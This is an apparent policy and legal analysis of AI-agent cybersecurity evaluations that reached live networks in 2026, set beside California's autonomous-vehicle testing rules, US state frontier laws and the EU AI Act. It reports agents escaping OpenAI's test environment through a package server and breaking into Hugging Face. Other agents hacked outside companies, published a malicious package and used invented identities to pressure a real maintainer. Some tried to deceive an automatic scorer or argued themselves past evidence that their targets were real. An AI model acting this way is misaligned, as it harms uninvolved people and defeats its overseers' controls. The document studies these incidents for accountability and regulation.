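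Tesla avoided a suspension by the California DMV by dropping "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It had already changed the name "Full Self-Driving" to make clear that a driver must supervise. In Europe, Tesla renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections (Lambert, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, 2026). The new California rules prohibit advertising that would lead a reasonable person to believe a vehicle is autonomous when it is not.

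### Rules outside California

US federal law regulates how vehicles are built and mostly leaves the states to decide which vehicles may drive on their roads. In December 2015, Congress exempted certain test vehicles from federal safety standards, such as those for controls and mirrors. The manufacturer must use the vehicle only for testing or evaluation and agree not to sell it afterwards. It must also have been selling vehicles certified to US standards before the exemption became law, which favours established carmakers over newer robotaxi companies. A company using the exemption still needs California's permission to drive on the state's roads.

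The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The order covers both automated driving and Level 2 systems, so Tesla has to report certain crashes under it even though California does not require the company to report as an autonomous-vehicle operator. The June 2025 version gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, including fatal ones. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. California has made these requirements part of its own rules, and they will still apply there if the federal agency withdraws its order.

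Texas long allowed driverless vehicles without a special permit, but under a 2025 law, commercial services have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles since May 2026 to carry passengers or goods without a human driver. Applicants declare, among other things, that their vehicles can obey traffic laws and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and they give the state a plan for emergency crews. Texas does not require a set number of test miles or a separate testing permit. The line between testing and deployment depends on whether the vehicle operates commercially without a driver, so an engineer supervising a prototype needs no authorisation. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Tesla describes its Austin service, which began in June 2025, as autonomous, a label it rejects for its California service.

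Britain allows trials on any public road without a special testing permit, provided that the vehicle is roadworthy and insured and a driver or operator, who may be outside the vehicle, is ready to take control. The government's code of practice recommends further precautions but is not law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created an authorisation system for self-driving vehicles and separate permits for passenger services. The government plans to put the authorisation system fully into effect in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, it announced that it would bring forward pilots of driverless passenger services to spring 2026.

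Germany's rules are closer to California's. Anyone testing automated or autonomous driving functions still in development on public roads needs a testing approval from the Federal Motor Transport Authority, and may use the vehicle only for testing. Someone must monitor the vehicle throughout, and for an autonomous system this must be a technical supervisor on site. Regular driverless operation requires a different operating permit and approval of the area where the vehicle will run. Like California, Germany requires permission for a staff-only test on a public road, but it is stricter about testing without a person on site.

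### What the reports have shown

California's permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the DMV's *DMV Latest News*. For years, the state's best-known measure of their progress was the disengagement, when a vehicle leaves autonomous mode because the system fails or the driver takes over. Companies had to report disengagements every year, and journalists used them to rank the companies.

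Ranking companies by their disengagement rates was misleading. For 2018, Waymo reported about one disengagement every 11,000 miles, while Apple reported almost one per mile. Apple explained that its drivers took control whenever the car met a situation the system had not yet proved it could handle, and that for part of the year it had counted disengagements very broadly. A cautious company could therefore look worse than one that let its software continue into a risky situation. Companies could also improve their figures by testing on easy roads.

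The California DMV abolished disengagement reports in 2026, explaining that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a test driver's intervention only when it responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must report it even if a simulation suggests that no crash would have followed. The narrower requirement removes much of the penalty for caution, but the company still decides whether an intervention responded to a malfunction or was merely a precaution.

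The new reports on hard braking rely less on judgement, because the rules set a numerical threshold. A company must report any braking that slows the vehicle by at least 3 metres per second, at a rate above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. The requirement applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, which excludes many residential streets, where a car is most likely to meet children or cyclists. The monthly reporting duties began only 120 days after the new rules took effect, so by December 2026 they had produced only a few months of data.

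Federal crash data have different weaknesses. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. It listed another 130 crashes involving automated driving systems. These figures do not show which technology is safer, because companies did not have to report how far the vehicles had travelled. Tesla receives data from its cars automatically, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains. The counts also include crashes that other drivers caused.

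Researchers can calculate crash rates when a company publishes its mileage. In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries. This is much stronger evidence than a disengagement rate because it measures harm directly. But the researchers work for Waymo, and the result depends on how they estimated the human rate and provides little evidence about less mature systems. California's new quarterly mileage reports should make similar comparisons possible for other deployed fleets.

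## AI agent evaluations that reached live networks

In 2026, several AI developers discovered only afterwards that agents under evaluation had been acting on strangers' computers. The agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, in which the task is usually to break into a computer set up for the purpose. Testers often switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, to find out what the model could do for an attacker who got round them.

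The cases differ in how the agents reached a live network. Some testers connected the agents on purpose, either with the network owner's permission or without asking the people the agents might affect. Others connected them by mistake, believing the agents were isolated. OpenAI put its agents in an isolated test environment, but they got out.

### Connected with the owner's permission

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten human professionals look for weaknesses in a large research university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave more points for serious or technically difficult findings. ARTEMIS, an agent they built, found nine valid vulnerabilities and outscored nine of the ten professionals.

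The university had agreed to the test. Its policy on reporting vulnerabilities protected testers who followed it and banned destructive actions. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while one of the university's IT staff watched the network for problems. No agent left the agreed scope, and the researchers worked with the IT staff to fix what the testers found.

Two existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models and never refused. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to the software and prompts around the models. A test can therefore run without a developer's safeguards even if nobody has asked the developer to switch them off.

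Permission for the evaluation came from the university, not from each student and employee who used its machines. Ordinary penetration tests also rely on the organization's permission. The researchers acknowledge that a test can disrupt services or damage data for uninvolved people. They also write of "deploying agents on production systems", although they were running an evaluation.

This good record is weak evidence about newer models. The agents ran on models from 2025, and most declared their work finished early, one in under 20 minutes. Constant human supervision is practical for a handful of agents, but not for the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in July 2026.

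### Connected without the consent of those affected

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, gave its agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It did not arrange for anyone outside AISI to take part. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking.

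In ten runs between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. By these figures, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents used what it had left there. AISI found no resulting harm but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

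AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. The faulty prompt explains only part of the behaviour, since agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed.

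AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July and shut down every run within an hour. The team detected this through general security monitoring because AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran. By then, the earliest actions had gone unnoticed for about three days. AISI contacted GitHub and the other affected parties and made the incident public on 4 August (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

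AISI had opened the connection itself, so no agent escaped. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The agents first acted against outsiders four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Connected by mistake

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, covered 141,006 evaluation runs, and had found three incidents by the next day. In August, Anthropic discovered a fourth in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe.

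All four incidents involved "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company that builds evaluations, supplied the exercises. Anthropic uses them before release to measure a model's hacking ability and decide what safeguards it needs. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. None of the prompts specified which computers the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect released versions, though Anthropic had not removed their safety training in the first three incidents.

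| Model | Outsiders affected | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | Third parties whose systems it broke into in January 2026 | Not yet studied in depth; it had tried to abort the task and could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A company that shared its name with the fictional target; the model copied user data and deleted records | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and carried on |
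| Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and a security company whose database it entered | Suspected that the internet was real, then convinced itself otherwise |
| Internal research model, one run | A company whose application it broke into after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The table lists seven runs, but Anthropic's July account lists six because it predates the discovery of the Opus 4.6 case. Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

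Anthropic notified the three organisations it then knew of on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly three days later. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest of those three incidents, a break-in in April, had gone undetected for about three months, and the Opus 4.6 case went undetected for about seven. Anthropic has since published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement that gives the evaluation organisation METR wide access to investigate all four incidents.

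In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

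Experiments on the transcripts support this view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly identified the evidence as real in about 1% of steps. Adding stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but no more likely to stop. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet made it abandon its original route every time, and in 22% of those trials it looked for a simulated alternative.

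Reminders also had limited effect. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of trials if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three turns since. The internal model may also have stopped by chance, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran that part of the transcript. Clear instructions would probably have reduced the harm, but cutting the internet connection would have prevented it. Anthropic's mistaken prompt cannot fully explain Mythos 5's behavior, because the model also targeted outsiders in AISI's test, where the internet connection was deliberate.

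Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The model was Muse Spark. A spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

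Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran, but the public did not learn of it until Google confirmed it in September. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI has also disclosed an incident involving Irregular. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI describes that incident as separate from the Hugging Face break-in. Four competing developers had relied on the same supplier, so a single check of its network connections could have protected outsiders from all four.

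### The agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment

OpenAI ran a benchmark called ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that only a few of its staff used and that it never intended to release. The benchmark measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software, and each of its 898 tasks has a flag to retrieve. OpenAI (2026) explains that it switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking, so that it could estimate the models' maximum ability. The agents also lacked the system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

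The agents were meant to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another. They could install software from a package server inside OpenAI's research network, and they reached the internet by exploiting flaws in that server. They then turned to Hugging Face to look for material related to their tasks.

OpenAI's agents were instructed to exploit a particular program. Some of them recognised that they were attacking an outside company, whereas Anthropic's models mostly treated their targets as simulated. One OpenAI agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, and another noted that its task did not extend to Hugging Face.

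Many agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with each other during the incident. Some agents took larger risks the longer they worked on a test with no achievable answer and no easy way to give up.

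| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at around this time an OpenAI team notices such activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decide not to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the package server fail, and OpenAI takes it offline |
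| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
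| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

### Who noticed the break-in

Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, within days, using a monitoring system that relies partly on language models. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but says the company did not know which model the system used. When Hugging Face staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on the company's own computers. The attacking agents had been running with safeguards of this kind turned off.

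OpenAI's decisive alert came 11 days after its agents had regained internet access, and 22 days after staff had traced an earlier alert to ExploitGym. It concerned an attack on OpenAI's own computers that agents had continued after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but says the leaders handling the server failure in July did not know the extent of the agents' communications.

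The five days between the two companies' announcements also mattered to Hugging Face, which had treated the intrusion as a crime. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### Which outsiders the agents affected

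OpenAI's technical report gives the fullest list of what the agents did. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data, some of which they copied to a public page. Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

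Other companies' customers were affected too. In July OpenAI reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read data. Its August report describes how the agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and operated from it. Modal's own platform remained secure.

OpenAI's agents had also accessed outside systems before July, during training rather than evaluation. On 13 May, an agent with permitted internet access used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking the May activity to the July break-in. Covering only evaluations would still leave out some of the people whose credentials the agents used.

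### Differing figures and explanations

Early news reports described two models escaping, while later ones mentioned hundreds of agents. Both are correct, because a developer can run many agents on one model at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of these used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A shorter summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and the internal research model for most of the rest.

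The number of actions depends on the source. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 events in its log of the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted for one another, many of them unrelated to Hugging Face.

Accounts of how long the incident lasted differ for a similar reason. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's full account runs from the first failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May to the attack on its own computers on 19 July. Three days is the right figure for the harm to Hugging Face, but ten weeks is a better measure of how long OpenAI had to notice that its test environment was failing.

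The accounts also differ on the purpose of the attack. OpenAI said in July that the agents were looking for test solutions, and a late-July article in Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within about four hours, the agents had found a general way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's August account gives the same main aim, though some agents also searched for solutions. Since OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

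Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for the research organisation Redwood Research. The three took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, and they spent six days at its offices. But OpenAI chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read about 1,300 long transcripts. Their findings are therefore stronger on how the agents they studied behaved than on exact totals.

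Their remit also excluded the extent of the security damage and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The evidence about what happened inside Hugging Face comes mainly from the two companies. The companies' separate investigations matched on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. This is good evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but it does not show that either company found everything the agents did.

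## How current definitions classify those evaluations

None of these evaluations counts as deployment under the state frontier laws, because the outsiders they affected never received a model. It is less certain whether California required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such a test.

### Why a break-in is not a deployment in the three states

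Under the California text stored by CounselStack, deploying a frontier model means letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. Hugging Face could do none of these things. The agents ran commands on its servers, but its staff could not give the agents a task or copy the model behind them. Under this definition, the agents' activity on those servers therefore did not amount to deploying the model to Hugging Face.

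Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI), a third party, access to their models. That access falls under the exception for evaluation because the exception depends on the primary purpose of the access. It still applies even though AISI's agents later bothered strangers. Lin and colleagues tested agents on a university network using models that developers had already released, so their study involved no new deployment.

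The classification is therefore the same whether testers connect an agent on purpose, connect it by mistake or fail to contain it. The case would be harder if an agent copied its weights to a stranger's server or opened a public page where anyone could give it instructions. Outsiders could then use the model, and a regulator might argue that the developer had made it available by failing to contain it. The developer would reply that "make available" implies a decision.

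### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident

The duty to report critical safety incidents does not depend on deployment. In July 2026, when only California's law was in force, Arnold and Llerena compared the break-in with the statutory definition and concluded that OpenAI arguably did not have to report it. The same analysis will apply in New York and Illinois from January.

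Arnold and Llerena rule out the three categories of incident that require actual harm. For example, OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured. That leaves the category for deceptive models, which covers the break-in only if it meets all three of the category's elements.

**Deception of the developer.** The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have done so, since they bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But they also think the agents may simply have used every available means to solve their tasks. In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

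The August investigations supplied some of that evidence by showing that the agents had looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The scorer belonged to OpenAI, so this deception was aimed at the developer, unlike the use of stolen credentials at Hugging Face. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer measures performance and is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. Breaking out through the package server certainly subverted a control, but exploiting a software flaw is not obviously deception, since it can be done without misleading anyone.

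The deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a controlled environment, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.

**Increased catastrophic risk.** The episode must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena think is the hardest element to satisfy. Autonomous hacking ability can make an agent's actions more harmful, but so can most improvements in AI models. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

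The break-in arguably qualifies as a reportable incident. The conduct listed in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The break-in involved both, though not at the scale the definition requires. This category of incident also requires increased risk, not harm, and the statute doesn't specify what the risk must have increased from. If the comparison is with what OpenAI knew beforehand, the discovery that hundreds of agents could attack another company for days before OpenAI noticed plausibly shows a material increase. The incident adds much less if the comparison is with the risk that any model of similar ability poses, so a developer deciding whether to report has a reason to prefer that comparison.

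The later evidence therefore strengthens the case on deception but does not settle the risk element. It also came too late to help with a reporting decision. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, about three weeks before OpenAI and METR published their findings. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it owes a report, although reports exist to help governments learn about such things.

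The other incidents fit the definition less well. In AISI's test, an agent invented identities to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project, not the model's developer. AISI doesn't train frontier models, so any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic or OpenAI. In Anthropic's own tests, the models mostly treated their targets as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that could mislead whoever installed it, but this did not deceive Anthropic.

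### Does California's law exclude evaluations?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason why OpenAI had nothing to report: the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

The statute doesn't support KQED's reading. Its exception for evaluations appears only in the category for deceptive models, so a death caused by an agent that escaped from a test would be reportable like any other. Even within that category, the exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out the deception. Its phrase "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer in order to subvert the developer's own controls. ExploitGym invites models to defeat security measures, but it gave its agents other software to attack, so it would fit the exception only if "this behavior" meant defeating controls of any kind. The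 separate exception in the definition of "deploy" doesn't apply either, because it concerns access for third parties and OpenAI ran this test itself.

KQED also says the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but that is true of only three of the four categories. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exception is better. KQED may still be right that OpenAI owed no report, but the reason would be that the incident did not meet the risk element. The choice of reading affects future tests because KQED's would automatically exempt a developer whose agent falsifies its logs during a hacking evaluation, which the statute does not do.

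California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, appears not to have said publicly whether it considers the break-in reportable. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities. Those could include the Office, but contact would not necessarily mean OpenAI had filed a formal report.

### Küsters's case that the EU has no claim to a report

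Anselm Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. OpenAI had not released the model and the evaluation was internal, so he thinks Article 2(8) excludes the evaluation as testing. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but Küsters thinks this duty applies only to models on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release.

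The definition of a general-purpose model supports the same conclusion. A commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) stresses that the definition excludes models still in development. On this reading, the research model that did most of the work in July might never legally count as a general-purpose model, however capable it is, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

Küsters's argument is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the announcement KQED quotes, OpenAI distinguishes Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that it had already released Sol. If Sol was on the EU market by July, Article 2(8) no longer exempted tests of it, even internal ones. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents' activity, but Article 55(1)(c) doesn't set a minimum share. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, but that wouldn't help it either, because they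 are part of the product around the model and the duty concerns the model.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude, contrary to Küsters, that the break-in is reportable. They warn that future incidents may not be, because an escape involving only unreleased models would be much harder to bring within Article 55.

The Act might also require Anthropic or OpenAI to report on AISI's test, but only for models they already offered in the EU. Anthropic ran its own exercises before release, when the exclusion applies most strongly. But if Anthropic later offers such a model in the EU, its duties cover risks from the model's whole history, and it could hardly omit a break-in from its assessment.

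A reportable event must also be a "serious incident", and DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms in the Act's definition are vague or undefined. The Hugging Face case may best fit the part of the definition on fundamental rights, because the agents copied private data and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Whether it fits depends largely on whether the data concerned identifiable people.

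### What OpenAI has reported to the Commission

OpenAI's own conduct doesn't settle where the threshold lies. On 7 September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about a different episode, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), in which thousands of the company's agents allegedly took control of a German website in May.

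Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the event meets the definition. The site was a dormant wiki, nobody died, and critical infrastructure kept running. The Commission did not name the article under which OpenAI filed. Hennis points out that under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company risks less by reporting a doubtful case. The Code also directs signatories to consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, although the Act never mentions near misses.

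According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), however, OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, known as "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office about it.

Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed their incidents to the Commission before the public knew, according to a report carried by Euronext. This contradicts the complaint by Brando Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a blog post. But a private briefing is weak evidence of a legal duty to report, since a company has good reasons to warn its regulator before bad news comes out.

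### Whether the EU exclusion lapses on a live network

The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were real, so one could argue that the exclusion stopped applying as soon as the agents reached them. The argument has some appeal, because a test on a live network can hurt uninvolved people, and that is a good reason to keep real-world tests within the Act.

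However, Article 3(57) covers only tests of a system "for its intended purpose". OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face and had tried to keep them off the internet. Anthropic believed its targets were fictional. AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, but their task did not include pressing a stranger to accept malicious code.

The definition fits the university study best, because Lin and colleagues built ARTEMIS to find weaknesses in real networks and then tried it on one. However, the definition also requires checking the system's compliance with the Act, which they were not doing. They could also invoke the separate exemption for systems built only for science. The argument is therefore strongest for a test that the network's owner had agreed to, and weakest for an escape.

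A lawyer might argue that evaluation is the intended purpose of a research model. Intended purpose depends on the provider's own documents, and a company could describe a model as existing only for experiments. To agree, a court would have to accept that this purpose included attacking an outside company, even though the developer had built barriers to prevent it.

Even if the argument succeeded and the exclusion no longer applied, the test would fall within the Act, but the AI Office would have little to enforce. The Act's conditions for real-world tests (a plan, approval and consent) apply only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose agent usually isn't one. The duties in Article 55 depend on placing the model on the market, not on where a test takes place.

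The Act's territorial scope is another obstacle. Article 2(1) requires a link to the EU, such as releasing the system there or having someone there use its output. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a US address does not put a lab beyond the EU regulator's reach. That is true of a company that offers its models in the EU, as OpenAI does, but it doesn't mean the Act covers a test in California of a model that nobody in the EU can use. Some of the people affected by the break-in were in the EU, but they were not using the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

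### Evaluation as the provider's own use

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. OpenAI used its agents when it ran ExploitGym, so it might seem to have put them into service.

Under this reading, Article 2(8) would exclude almost nothing, because nobody can test a system without running it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* cites the Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, which says a product is put into service when an end user first uses it for its intended purpose. Pistillo accepts that testing before that point is arguably excluded from the Act. An escape during testing does not change this, since the provider has not begun to rely on the system for anything.

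How OpenAI's staff used the research model outside the evaluation matters more. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and argues that a company cannot assume such models are out of scope. If some of the few employees with access worked in the EU and already used the model for everyday tasks, then on Pistillo's reading, OpenAI would have put a system into service before July. The exclusion would then have ended, and under Recital 97 the model inside that system would count as placed on the market, which could make Article 55 apply.

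If all those employees worked in California, or used the model only for science, this route would probably fail. The classification would then depend on who had been using the model, where and for what, rather than on what the agents did to Hugging Face.

### The Commission's position

The Commission has said more than any American agency about its view of these events, though not in a formal decision. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an anonymous official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official thought had happened with Hugging Face.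 The Commission apparently compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagreed. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

Scannell's reading fits the Act's text better. The Act applies when a company places something on the market, which means supplying it, whereas the official's version applies when something affects the market. An escaped virus can do great damage to a market without anyone having supplied it. The official's version also covers only escapes, so it would leave out Anthropic's tests, where the agents had an open connection from the start. The AI Office still sent Anthropic a request for information.

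Those requests don't show that the AI Office considers the tests themselves covered. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the requests deal partly with security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Both companies offer other models in the EU, and the Commission may ask how they manage those models' risks whether or not a test in July is covered.

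In September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). That is a serious threat to a company with models on sale, but the Commission cannot recall a model that nobody outside the company has received.

### What California's road rule would say

California's rules for autonomous vehicles do not apply to software agents, but they show how a rule based on location would treat the same tests. A prototype needs a permit on a public road but not on a private track, and any use on public roads outside an approved testing programme counts as deployment.

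An isolated test environment resembles the private track, as does the university's network, because its owner had agreed to the test. AISI's open connection to the internet is more like a public road, so AISI would have needed a permit before the first run, whether or not its agents went on to harm anyone. Anthropic would have been like a company whose test car left the track through a gate that the company hadn't noticed was open. The mistake might reduce the penalty, but the car would still have been on the road without a permit.

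OpenAI's case resembles a prototype car breaking through the fence of a test track. It is debatable whether a company "uses" a vehicle that has escaped its control, but the regulator would hardly accept that the drive was still a track test. The comparison is imperfect because roads are public and servers are not, and even a testing permit does not allow a car to enter private property.

The table applies each law to the facts published by December 2026. The road rule appears only by analogy.

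| Test | Deployment under the state laws? | Critical safety incident? | Within the EU AI Act? | Road rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected on purpose, with the owner's permission (university network) | No (clear) | No (clear) | Possibly, unless exempt as science (disputed) | No permit needed (clear) |
| Connected on purpose, without asking those affected (AISI) | No (clear) | No (clear) | Only through duties on models already on the EU market (disputed) | Permit needed (clear) |
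| Connected by mistake (Anthropic) | No (clear) | Probably not (clear for most runs) | Probably not before release (disputed) | Permit needed (clear) |
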